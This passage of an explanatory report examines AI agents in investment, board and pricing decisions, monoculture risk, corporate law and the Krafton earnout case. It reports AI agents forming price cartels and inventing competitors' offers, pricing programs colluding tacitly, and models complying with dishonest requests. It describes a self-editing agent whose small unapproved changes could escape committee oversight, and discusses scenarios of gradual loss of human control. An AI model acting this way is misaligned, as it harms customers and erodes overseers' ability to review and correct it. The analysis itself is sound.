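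6. A chief investment officer agent combines the portfolios and writes a memo for the human board.

Ordinary code does the calculations, while language models interpret the results and choose between them, which leaves the models considerable freedom. In a run from March 2026, estimates of the yearly return on shares of large American companies ranged from 4.0 to 12.5 percent, depending on the method. A formula combined them into a figure of 7.9 percent, which the agent lowered to 6.8. The agent had to stay within the range of the estimates, but that range was 8.5 percentage points wide. Changing a forecast by that much could reverse many of an investment committee's decisions.

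Nineteen of the 21 portfolio methods are standard. Five are simple rules, such as putting the same amount into every asset. Five rely on forecasts of returns, and five use only estimates of risk. The other four aim mainly to limit large losses or to balance a few underlying sources of risk. The twentieth agent looks for a method that the others do not use. In March it chose one that spreads money as evenly as possible while keeping a minimum return for the risk taken. The last agent builds a portfolio as different as possible from the average of the others, while also keeping a minimum return for the risk taken.

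Each agent reviews two other portfolios and then votes, giving five points to its favourite, down to one point for its fifth choice, and taking two points from the one it likes least. The votes make up 40 percent of a method's score, and measures such as past returns for the risk taken and compliance with the client's policy make up 60 percent. The ranking had surprisingly little to do with where the money went:

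| Method | Rank after the vote | Share of the final mix |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum diversification | 1 | 3.1 percent |
| Black-Litterman, which adjusts market-implied returns | 2 | 3.3 percent |
| Volatility targeting | 18 | 6.7 percent |
| Weighting by market value | 19 | 11.1 percent |
| The deliberately different portfolio | 21 | 2.7 percent |

The top five methods together received 22.1 percent of the final mix, and the bottom five received 28.2 percent. Ang and colleagues say this is intentional. The vote is meant to find errors and expose disagreement, while the final agent chose a formula that favours portfolios close to the average of all 21 because forecasts of returns were unreliable at the time. That is a reasonable argument for averaging. But the vote excluded none of the 21 methods, and a trustee who hears that 21 agents debated and voted could easily assume that the winners got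 the most money.

### The investment policy as a boundary

Institutional investors already set out their aims and limits for human managers in an investment policy statement. Ang and colleagues use this document as the mandate for their AI agents. It contains limits the agents may not break and targets they may miss if they explain why. The example benchmark is 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds.

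| Limit or target | May the agents miss it? | Result in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the 18 asset classes | No | Met |
| Stay within 6 percent of the benchmark, measured by tracking error | No | 2.41 percent |
| Return 3 to 4 points above inflation | Yes | 6.87 percent expected, with inflation at 2.4 percent |
| Volatility of 8 to 12 percent | Yes | 7.54 percent |
| Largest fall in value of no more than 25 percent | Yes | 25.6 percent on past data |

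The portfolio missed two of the three flexible targets by small margins, and few investors will be alarmed by too little volatility. But a flexible limit on losses protects the institution only if somebody reads the explanation for a miss and is willing to reject it. Ang and colleagues recognise the danger of rubber-stamping and suggest that the committee record its response to every deviation. This safeguard takes little effort, and a company could use it for any system that recommends investments.

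As described, the agents recommend and people approve. An institution could tighten the limits, or loosen them and stop requiring approval, without changing the software. If it dropped that requirement, the agents would act alone within a mandate, and the choice between fixed and flexible limits would matter far more.

The system also includes an agent that compares earlier forecasts with results over three years and rewrites the other agents' instructions and code. Large changes need human approval, and the agent may not alter the investment policy. Small changes need no approval, so a series of them could add up to a large one. Ang and colleagues keep a log of every change, but to notice this, a person has to compare the current system with the one the committee approved, not only with last week's version.

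### What the run tested

The March run shows that the six stages can work together to produce a portfolio with a written explanation. Ang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether the portfolio is any good. They note that it was a single run, that another run for the same date might give a different result, and that no clean backtest is possible because the language models' training data already includes market history.

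They do compare the final portfolio with the benchmark on data from 1996 to 2026, holding the proportions constant. Its largest fall in value was 25.6 percent, against 34.3 percent for the benchmark. Ang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to its smaller holding of shares, 44.9 percent instead of 60. A rough calculation supports them. If the fall is proportional to the amount in shares, it should be

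34.3 percent × 44.9 ÷ 60 = 25.7 percent

An investor could have got almost the same protection without any agents by holding fewer shares and more cash. A useful test would be to run the system forward for several years alongside a simple average of the 19 standard methods. Those methods need no language model, so the comparison would show what the agents' judgment adds.

Even a good result would be hard to apply to a company's own businesses. The 18 asset classes have decades of market prices, and an investor can move 2 percent of a portfolio from one to another in a day. The food group has only a few years of accounts for its cafés and no market price for its frozen-meals business, and it cannot sell 2 percent of a production line. Written limits, recorded objections and a memo that explains deviations would carry over much better than the portfolio methods.

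### AlphaGPT and the search for trading ideas

Man Group, an investment manager, confirmed in mid-2025 that its computer-driven share trading unit had deployed a system named AlphaGPT, according to *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion post on CFA Institute's blog. AlphaGPT generates, codes and backtests trading ideas without human help. These tasks all come before a trade, so on this description the system informs or recommends. The post gives no returns for the system.

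A system that tests ideas with so little effort makes the optimizer's curse worse. Suppose every idea is worthless, and yearly returns vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percent. Over ten years of data, the best of 20 ideas will seem to earn about 6 percent a year, and the best of 1,000 about 10 percent.

A researcher who sees only the system's best-performing idea cannot tell whether it is a real discovery or luck. She needs to know how many ideas the system tried, and to test the best one on new data. Audited returns after fees would be better evidence than any number of backtests, though a fund's return also depends on the people who choose among the system's ideas.

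The CFA Institute post argues that when a system trades within set limits, the important decision is the design of those limits. It warns of "governance drift", in which a firm keeps giving a system more freedom without increasing oversight. Its example is Two Sigma, an investment firm where a researcher altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The firm paid $90 million in January 2025 to settle the resulting charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

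At Two Sigma, a person changed the models and others failed to stop him, somewhat as Zillow's managers allegedly raised the prices its software produced. The models themselves did not gain authority. A committee that controls a portfolio through a system's settings has to know who can change them, and it should receive a report whenever somebody does.

### What surveys and advisers report

Boards publish little about their use of AI, so surveys and people who work with many boards are important sources. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software for boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reports that 49 percent of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making as AI improves.

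This figure covers any board discussion of the question, so it doesn't show how many boards delegated decisions. A board could answer yes if it had discussed the question briefly and left every decision with people, or if it had handed over its purchasing. Even if the 400 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, and wider if only some of them were directors. People who answer a survey by a seller of board software may also be more interested in AI than most directors.

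Joanne McEnteggart has a broader view than most because her fund-services firm, IQ-EQ, administers around 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries. She told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy minutes. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, but calls this very uncommon. These accounts from different businesses are compatible, which is reassuring because software sellers gain from making AI on boards sound normal and recruiters gain from making it sound unusual.

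McEnteggart also says that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate. If so, those systems had more power, even without a formal vote, than SKAI, which has a vote but sits among people who almost never disagree. When an eight-member board splits four to four and follows the software's advice, that advice determines the outcome. Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, thinks giving AI a legal vote would be dangerous, but a rule against it would not prevent a divided board from deferring to AI.

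AI can also shift power between managers and directors before a meeting starts. Brian Stafford, who runs the board-software company Diligent, says that some executives are experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions. Rehearsal could improve proposals. But if the head of the café division can try 50 versions of a request on a replica of the finance chief, he may also learn which weaknesses she tends to overlook. Her approval would then be weaker evidence that the request is sound.

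Another chief executive told Stafford, half jokingly, that he would replace a couple of directors with AI at half the price and wanted to make them nervous. A director who can be dismissed for asking awkward questions is a poor check on a chief executive, and a program the chief executive buys and configures may be worse.

Surveys could measure delegation better by asking about actual decisions. A company could report how much it spent last year through decisions that took effect without a person's approval, and how often its board or investment committee rejected a system's recommendation. Both figures would be hard to collect at first, but auditors could check them against payment records and minutes. They could not do the same with a statement that a board is reviewing its use of AI.

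## What happens when many firms use similar systems

A company cannot learn how many competitors rely on the same software by auditing its own payment records and minutes. Firms that share a forecasting model may pursue the same acquisitions, make the same mistake in the same year, or raise their prices together. Researchers call shared reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop.

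### Two buyers and one forecast

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a tool can be the better choice for each firm and still leave the firms worse off as a group. In its model of hiring, each firm ranks the same candidates using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to all of them. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. The evaluators make independent mistakes, while every firm that uses the algorithm gets the same ranking with the same mistakes.

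Suppose the food group and a rival each want a stake in one of three start-ups. One is worth $10 million to whoever gets it, and the other two are worth nothing. An analyst ranks the good one first 60 percent of the time, and the program does so 70 percent of the time. When either ranks the wrong start-up first, the good one is equally likely to be second or third.

If each firm relies on its own analyst, the first buyer picks the good start-up 60 percent of the time. When the first buyer fails, the second succeeds 70 percent of the time, because the first has already taken one bad option. Together they find the good start-up in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88 percent of cases. If both firms use the program, the first buyer succeeds 70 percent of the time. When that buyer fails, the second has to take the next name on the same faulty list, which is right only half the time. Together they find the good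 start-up in 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85 percent of cases.

The table gives the food group's average gain, before the price of the stake:

| | Rival uses its analyst | Rival uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Food group uses its analyst | $4.40 million | $4.05 million |
| Food group uses the program | $5.05 million | $4.25 million |

The food group and its rival each do better with the program whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then gains $4.25 million instead of $4.40 million. They would find the good start-up most often, in 91 percent of cases, if only one of them used the program.

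The trap exists only if the program is right between about 67 percent and 76 percent of the time. Below that range, the second firm would keep its analyst. Above it, the program's accuracy would make up for the lost second opinion.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for two firms, such a range exists whenever two conditions hold. First, a firm that chooses second must do better with a separate, equally accurate ranking than with the next name on the ranking its competitor used. Second, it must do better when its competitor's ranking was less accurate. Several standard models of ranking meet both conditions. In one common model, however, sharing a ranking makes no difference, so every firm should use the most accurate one.

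The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, each worth between 0 and 1, each firm gets 0.551 on average with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss is about 4 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper) shows that firms that choose their advice selfishly still achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. In the start-up example they achieve 8.5 out of 9.1, or 93 percent.

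That reassurance does not apply to investments that can lose money, because the proof assumes that no candidate is worth less than zero. If each stake costs $4.3 million, the two firms average a profit of $0.10 million each with their analysts and a loss of $0.05 million each with the program, unless they stop buying. The model also assumes that firms compete for the same thing, so it suits acquisitions and stakes in start-ups much better than the food group's production line, which no rival can buy first.

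### Mistakes in the same year

Sharing a model also changes how many firms fail at once. If ten firms each have a 10 percent chance of making a bad investment, on average one of them will make one, whether or not they share a model. But if they share a model, it is much more likely that either none of them or several of them will.

| Source of the errors | Average number of firms that err | Chance that none errs | Chance that all ten err |
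|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 35 percent | 1 in 10 billion |
| Half from a shared fault | 1 | 55 percent | 5 percent |
| One shared model | 1 | 90 percent | 10 percent |

Ten firms that share one model look safer in most years than firms that use different models, because in nine years out of ten none of them makes a mistake. An investor who owns shares in all ten still bears the risk they share, as the portfolio variance formula implies.

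The average cost stays the same only if one firm's failure does not make another's worse. Suppose ten firms each have a one in ten chance of making a bad investment in a $10 million plant, whose equipment resells for $6 million if one firm sells but $2 million if all ten sell at once. If their errors are independent, the firms together lose about $4 million on average, as long as two or three failures barely affect the resale price. If they share a model, they lose $80 million one time in ten, an average of $8 million. Lenders and suppliers that can survive one bankrupt customer may also fail if they lose ten.

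The shared fault may be hard to spot beforehand. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how AI agents in one system can all fail for the same reason, which a supervisor may mistake for agreement between independent checks. A board can make the same mistake about competitors. Nine other food companies' plans to build frozen-meals plants do very little to confirm the board's forecast if all nine used the same model. One advantage of a shared model is that, once the fault is found, a single correction repairs it for everyone.

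### The same advice for every company

Firms that use the same language model may get different answers because they ask different questions and supply different data. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested how much a company's situation affects the advice in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*. They gave seven leading models seven basic strategic choices between two options and varied the type of company, such as a start-up or a conglomerate, according to University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*. Whatever the company, the models mostly chose differentiation over selling a standard product, helping workers over replacing them, and long-term over short-term strategies. The models answered tens of thousands of such requests, according to IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI*.

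Even a modest bias on each dilemma makes companies much more likely to get identical advice. If a model chose at random, two companies would get the same advice on all seven dilemmas 1 time in 128. If it instead chose the fashionable option 90 percent of the time on each dilemma, an assumed figure, they would get the same advice on all seven about 1 time in 4.

McBride (2026) offers a possible reason in *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper. Language models are sensitive to how often something appears in their training data, and business writing probably contains far more praise for differentiation than for selling a cheap, ordinary product. Advice to differentiate may be wrong for a company whose only advantage is low cost.

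*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) used data from a leading start-up accelerator and a start-up competition, and found that the models of the time could produce and judge strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Even at that quality, a hundred companies could receive much the same plan, though each plan might be sensible on its own.

But similar advice does not always lead to similar portfolios. If the food group and its rival are both told to differentiate, one may develop vegan meals while the other buys a chain of bakeries. Managers also ignore advice. And consultants spread business fashions long before language models did. Romasanta and colleagues tested what models recommend, but did not track how companies then invested. A direct test would compare firms' spending before and after they adopted the same model, and check whether it converged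 more than spending at similar firms that did not adopt it.

Theory suggests that the effect could build over time. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces a 2026 special issue of *Strategy Science*, describes a paper by Neshenko and Ryall on competing AI systems that learn from feedback. Such systems may settle into a stable pattern in which innovation stops until people introduce an outside idea. For example, a pricing program cannot learn from the sales of a product that no company has launched.

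### Pricing programs that stop competing

Joint effects are easier to detect in prices, because outsiders can observe prices. The simulated vending-machine agents that formed cartels did so by writing to one another, but pricing programs may be able to coordinate prices without communicating.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns in each situation and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. The programs were not told to cooperate and could not send messages, but they still learned to charge more than competing firms would. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price as well, and both then returned to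 the high price over several rounds.

That response keeps a high price stable. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at the high price and $5 a day in a price war. One could earn $14 for a day by undercutting the other, a gain of $4, but would then lose $5 for every day of the war. Undercutting therefore loses money if the war lasts even one day. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this in a market that hardly changed. Few real companies would wait that long, but a retailer could shorten the wait by training its program in a simulation first.

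In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect at German petrol stations. They could not see which stations had bought pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, but not at those with a local monopoly. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software.

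The pattern fits weaker competition much better than improved demand prediction, which should also have benefited stations without competitors. However, errors in guessing who had adopted the software could distort the pattern. The study also cannot show whether the programs learned to avoid price wars by themselves or their makers designed them to.

### RealPage

The largest legal dispute over pricing software involves a more direct link between competitors. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend rents to American landlords. In a wave of lawsuits in late 2022 and early 2023, plaintiffs accused RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators of colluding to raise rents (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The federal government brought its own case in August 2024.

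The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of RealPage's programs used confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, to recommend prices to each of those landlords. It also alleges that the programs had "guardrails", rules that could override the model and tended to push rents above the competitive level, and that landlords knew the software would align their prices.

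RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*, pays no penalty. It has to change the software instead:

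- With narrow exceptions, the program may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a price.
- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- RealPage may not stop or hinder landlords who want to reject a recommendation.
- If a landlord lets the program accept prices automatically, the landlord has to set the conditions for this individually.
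- Any limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months.

The rule on equal limits addresses a simple way to raise rents. Suppose the program may raise a rent by up to 5 percent at a time but cut it by only 1 percent. If the model recommends five increases and five cuts, all of the maximum size, the rent ends up 21 percent higher.

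The landlord's right to override a price would achieve little by itself, because a landlord who earns more by accepting the recommendation has no reason to reject it. Renters may pay too much even when the landlord has full effective control. The restrictions on data therefore matter more than the override. Human review, which protects a company from its system's mistakes, doesn't protect customers when the system is working to the company's advantage.

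Renters brought separate claims, and on 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. About $222 million remains after lawyers' fees and other expenses, but before administration costs. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market. On a rent of $1,500 a month, that would be $30 to $195 a month.

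The landlords deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations, so neither the settlements nor the estimates prove that the software raised rents. RealPage is not one of the settling companies, and the renters' claims against it continue. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's case also remained open after RealPage settled with the Justice Department. The state alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

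### How competition could take control from people

In the RealPage case, people stood to gain from the software and could have stopped using it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a more extreme possibility in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In its stories, humanity goes extinct without any single person or machine causing it. In one of them, automated companies in fields such as construction and manufacturing trade with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure to produce drives this process and persists no matter who runs any particular company.

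*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, extends the idea from companies to governments and culture. It quotes Critch and Russell (2023), who warn of "a gradual handing-over of control from humans to AI systems" under competitive pressure. For companies, the combined argument runs as follows:

1. Firms that let software decide are faster and cheaper than firms that wait for people, so competition pushes all of them to automate.
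2. Automated firms prefer to deal with one another, and in time supply one another with most of what they need.
3. As companies stop needing people's work, employees and owners lose much of their practical influence over them.
4. Governments cannot restore that influence, because they too come to depend on the automated economy.

All of these steps can happen when every system works correctly. Suppose ten food companies compete every day for a batch of surplus fish, and the seller accepts the first reasonable offer. While a person at each company approves every offer, each company wins about one day in ten. The first company to let its program make offers without approval wins almost every day, so the others do the same. Each company then wins about one day in ten again, but nobody reviews the purchases. Every program bought fish at a fair price, and no company chose to end human review across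 the industry.

The ordering systems at Amazon and Alibaba are good evidence that competition favours automation in frequent operating choices. But firms differ in their data and aims, so they need not all automate the same decisions. A café chain that sells local food may gain little from a purchasing program that suits a discount supermarket. Speed also matters much less in portfolio choices. An acquisition takes months to complete, so a week of board review adds little delay. Zillow lost a lot of money after it sped up its home buying. The argument that competition favours automation is therefore much better supported for routine purchasing than for buying and selling whole businesses.

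There is hardly any evidence that automated firms could do without everyone else. The agent-run shop in San Francisco still needed people to sign its lease, and the businesses that agents started themselves all lost money. Automated firms would also need customers. A company that makes frozen meals, for example, cannot ignore the households that eat them. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that customers' power depends on their income. If people earn less because companies no longer need their work, their spending will matter less to firms, which will turn to buyers with more money, including other automated firms. But households can remain the main customers even without wages if they own the companies through shares and pension funds, or receive part of the profits through taxes.

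Owners can also replace managers, human or automated. A company that served its shareholders perfectly might automate everything, join the production web and pay them larger dividends. Critch therefore has to explain when such a company would start using its resources against its owners' interests. One answer is that competition continues after a manager is dismissed. If the owners of one fish buyer insist on human approval, their company loses its sales to the other nine. Another is that owners may no longer understand the business well enough to know what to ask for. The accountants who struggled without their software had lost such knowledge, but their managers could still switch the software off.

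The influence of ordinary employees is easier to overlook. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them. A planner who warns that a plant is unsafe limits what the company can do, even without a formal vote. In the dice and tax experiments, language models complied with dishonest requests more often than people did. This is small-scale evidence that replacing employees with models could weaken this human check, but it does not show that the loss would spread through a whole economy.

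The strongest objection to the claim that competition leaves firms no choice is that laws can bind every competitor at once. If a law made all ten fish buyers wait an hour for human approval, none would lose business to the others by complying. The RealPage settlement shows that a government can change how a widely used program works, including the age of its training data. But the judge approved the settlement more than three years after the first lawsuits, and it covers only one company in one country. Several governments would have to agree on an equivalent rule for firms that trade across borders, and each might hope to attract business by staying out.

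The argument is least tested on whether governments would remain willing to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to shape politics and culture, which would weaken the demand for such rules just as they became more necessary. Companies have always influenced laws, but governments have also broken up monopolies and banned profitable products. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI will keep advancing without interruption. A serious accident or a costly failure shared by many firms could interrupt that progress, and would give governments a reason to intervene while companies still depended on people.

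## Who is responsible in law and in ethics

Suppose the food group pays $60 million for a chain of bakeries. An AI system from an outside supplier forecast that the chain would bring in $9 million of cash a year and recommended the deal. The head of acquisitions took the recommendation to the board, and the directors approved it. But the forecast had not accounted for the fact that most of the shops' leases were about to expire and that rents would rise sharply. The bakeries bring in only $4 million a year, and two years later the company writes off $35 million.

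The company bears this loss, and its shareholders bear it indirectly. A wrong forecast does not by itself oblige anyone to repay them. To recover money, the company, or shareholders suing on its behalf, would have to show that a director or manager broke a duty, or that the supplier broke a promise or misled the company.

### Who may be a director, and what directors may delegate

Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one natural person on each board and lets other companies fill the remaining seats. In 2015 Parliament passed a rule that would require all directors to be human, with some exceptions, but a decade later the government had not brought it into force. An AI system cannot be a director under either law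 because it is not a legal person of any kind. Kazakhstan's financial regulator reached the same conclusion about SKAI.

A board can follow a system's advice at every meeting, but the human directors are responsible for the result. British law also recognises shadow directors, people whose instructions the directors are used to following and who can therefore owe duties to the company. Somebody who steered a board by secretly changing the software's settings might be a shadow director, although the software itself cannot be.

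Delaware boards may leave most decisions to officers, as long as the board still directs the company's management. The board itself must vote on certain acts, such as approving a merger agreement. In the UK, a company's articles usually let directors delegate their powers widely, but section 173 of the Companies Act requires each director to exercise independent judgment.

The leading British case on delegation concerns Barings, a bank that collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid enormous losses. His superiors had accepted his reported profits without understanding how supposedly safe trading could earn so much. In a 1999 ruling on whether to ban three of them from serving as directors, the High Court held that directors may delegate and trust capable people to a reasonable extent, but must still supervise them and understand the business well enough to do so.

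The same reasoning should apply to a system that buys equipment within a mandate. Since the law treats software as a tool, the board has in effect delegated to the people who run the system, and if the mandate doesn't name any of them, the board has no one to supervise.

### Relying on a report that software produced

Directors cannot check every lease themselves. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects them if they rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects them if they rely in good faith on outside experts, as long as the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

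An AI system is not an officer, an employee or any other person. Directors who rely directly on its output may therefore fall outside the wording, although a court might treat the output as a company record. Their legal position is stronger if the head of acquisitions presents the forecast as her own report, explains how she tested it, and takes questions. The company therefore has a practical reason to have a competent person test the forecast and present it to the board, even if she does not change it.

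Even reliance on a human expert has limits. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), a dispute over a Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways to defeat the reliance defence. One is to show that the board overlooked an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert had advised. The expiry dates of a bakery chain's leases might well be such an issue. The UK has no equivalent provision, so its courts would ask whether the reliance was reasonable under the general duty of care, skill and diligence.

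### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess directors' informed, good-faith decisions. Delaware courts presume that a decision meets this standard, and a challenger has to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves. English law has no rule of that name, but its courts are also reluctant to judge honest commercial decisions in hindsight.

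The standard example of poor preparation is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Delaware then let companies add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have such a clause.

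The result for the food group's directors therefore depends much more on how they decided than on how much money the company lost:

| What happened at the board meeting | Likely result in Delaware |
|---|---|
| The directors asked what could halve the forecast and received a plausible but wrong answer | The rule protects them |
| They approved the deal in five minutes because the system had scored it 91 out of 100 | They may lose the rule's protection but, with a charter clause, would probably pay nothing |
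| One director had hidden a stake in the system's supplier | That director may have to pay, because the clause does not cover disloyalty |

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, describe a case like the last one, in which the supplier has trained the system on data that subtly favour certain acquisition targets. The director never needs to argue for a deal, because the system already ranks it highly. Montagnani and Passador want directors to disclose any influence over the AI systems a board uses, and any benefit from them, just as they already disclose a stake in the company being bought. A company could adopt this rule at little expense, without waiting for a court to require it.

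### The duty to monitor

Directors must also monitor the company between decisions. In *Caremark* (1996), the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system that would alert them if the company was breaking the law. Later rulings made clear that directors are liable if they never tried to set one up, or if they had one and knowingly ignored its warnings, though both are hard to prove.

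*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was one of the few claims to get past the first stage. Shareholders sued the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and did not regularly discuss it, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Montagnani and Passador take this as a sign that a board may be liable for leaving a critical AI system off its agenda.

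That conclusion does not fit the bakery purchase well. In a 2009 case against Citigroup, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because the duty to monitor does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk. A loss on an acquisition is a business risk, but an AI purchasing agent that invents competitors' offers or joins a price cartel, as agents did in the vending-machine simulations, exposes the company to lawsuits and penalties. If the food group's directors received two reports of such conduct and did nothing, shareholders would have a much stronger case.

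Senior managers have a similar duty within their own areas, as the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. They may also be easier to hold liable than the directors, because Delaware does not let a charter clause protect officers from the company's claims for carelessness. If the head of acquisitions counts as an officer and never checked the leases, a claim against her would be stronger than one against the board that trusted her.

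### Assisting judgment or replacing it

Montagnani and Passador argue that reliance on AI weakens the reason for the business judgment rule. In their account, courts defer to directors because directors are the main decision-makers and know more about the decision than a judge. This is no longer true if a board adopts the output of a system that it neither understands nor questions. They conclude that deference is justified only where a system assists human judgment and does not replace it, because otherwise the rule may protect directors who have given up their discretion.

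Montagnani and Passador support this with several Delaware cases in which directors relied on investment bankers with conflicts of interest, including cases over the sales of Del Monte Foods and Rural/Metro. The courts criticised boards that had not looked into those conflicts, and Montagnani and Passador expect future courts to demand similar care with AI. The comparison works well when the supplier gains from the deals its system recommends, but less well when the system is merely hard to understand. A banker's instinct about a price is also hard to inspect, and courts have not withdrawn their deference for that reason.

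The rule is also justified because judges are poor at evaluating business decisions and because directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would avoid worthwhile risks. Both reasons still apply when a program did most of the analysis. If a court stopped deferring whenever a board relied heavily on software, it would have to decide for itself whether the bakeries had looked like a good purchase.

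The opposite view is that relying on a better tool is itself careful conduct. An American shipping case, *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), gives this view some support. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about, and the court held that tugs without working radios were unseaworthy, even though few owners supplied them. Montagnani and Passador accept part of this argument. They say that once AI becomes standard for analysing risk, a board's failure to use it could be a breach of duty.

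The two views conflict when human review makes decisions worse. Suppose the food group considers 20 acquisitions and the system is right on 16. A board that always follows it is also right 16 times. A more active board overrules the system five times, but the system was right in three of those cases, so the board is right only 15 times. A rule that protected only the active board would protect the one with the worse record. The experiments on human review suggest that overruling can easily make decisions worse when the system is better at the task.

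For acquisitions, however, nobody has shown that a system is right 16 times out of 20, so a board that always follows its system is relying on a claim it cannot check. The case for always following the system is much stronger for frequent choices such as stock orders.

A board could also exercise judgment over the system instead of over each decision. It would test the system before use, set its mandate, regularly compare its forecasts with results, and stop it when the two diverge. Montagnani and Passador seem to allow this, because they say the legitimacy of deference depends on how boards select, supervise, question and constrain their systems. On that reading, a board could automate orders for frozen lasagne but would still need to ask about the leases before buying a bakery chain. Their test is a proposal for how courts should reason, and no court has yet had to apply their distinction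 to an acquisition.

### Krafton and the chief executive's chatbot

A dispute about an acquisition shows how a court treats a manager who takes advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that makes the underwater game *Subnautica*, for $500 million plus an earnout, an extra payment that depended on later revenue. The earnout was $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million and was capped at $250 million, which it would reach at revenue of about $150 million. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of the studio and let Krafton dismiss them only for specified causes.

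In May 2025 Krafton's finance team predicted that the release of *Subnautica 2* would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million. Vice Chancellor Will (2026) writes in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* that Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, then feared looking like a "pushover" and told a colleague, Maria Park, that for a director this would even be a breach of duty. Park warned him that if Krafton dismissed the three men for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and might be sued.

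Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He kept asking. At the chatbot's suggestion he set up a task force, and it later produced a plan for what to do if negotiations failed. The plan included appealing to fans, taking control of the studio's access to online game stores, and preparing materials for a legal defence. Krafton followed most of it over the next month and dismissed all three executives on 1 July.

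Will ruled in March 2026 that Krafton had broken the contract and that its later justifications for the dismissals were pretexts. She restored Gill to his job and extended the earnout period by the length of his absence. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger (2026), in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, call the order sweeping. A second phase was to decide damages, but the parties settled first. NSP News reports that a notice dismissing the lawsuit reached the court on 30 June. Holt (2026) reports in *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* that Gill was leaving once more.

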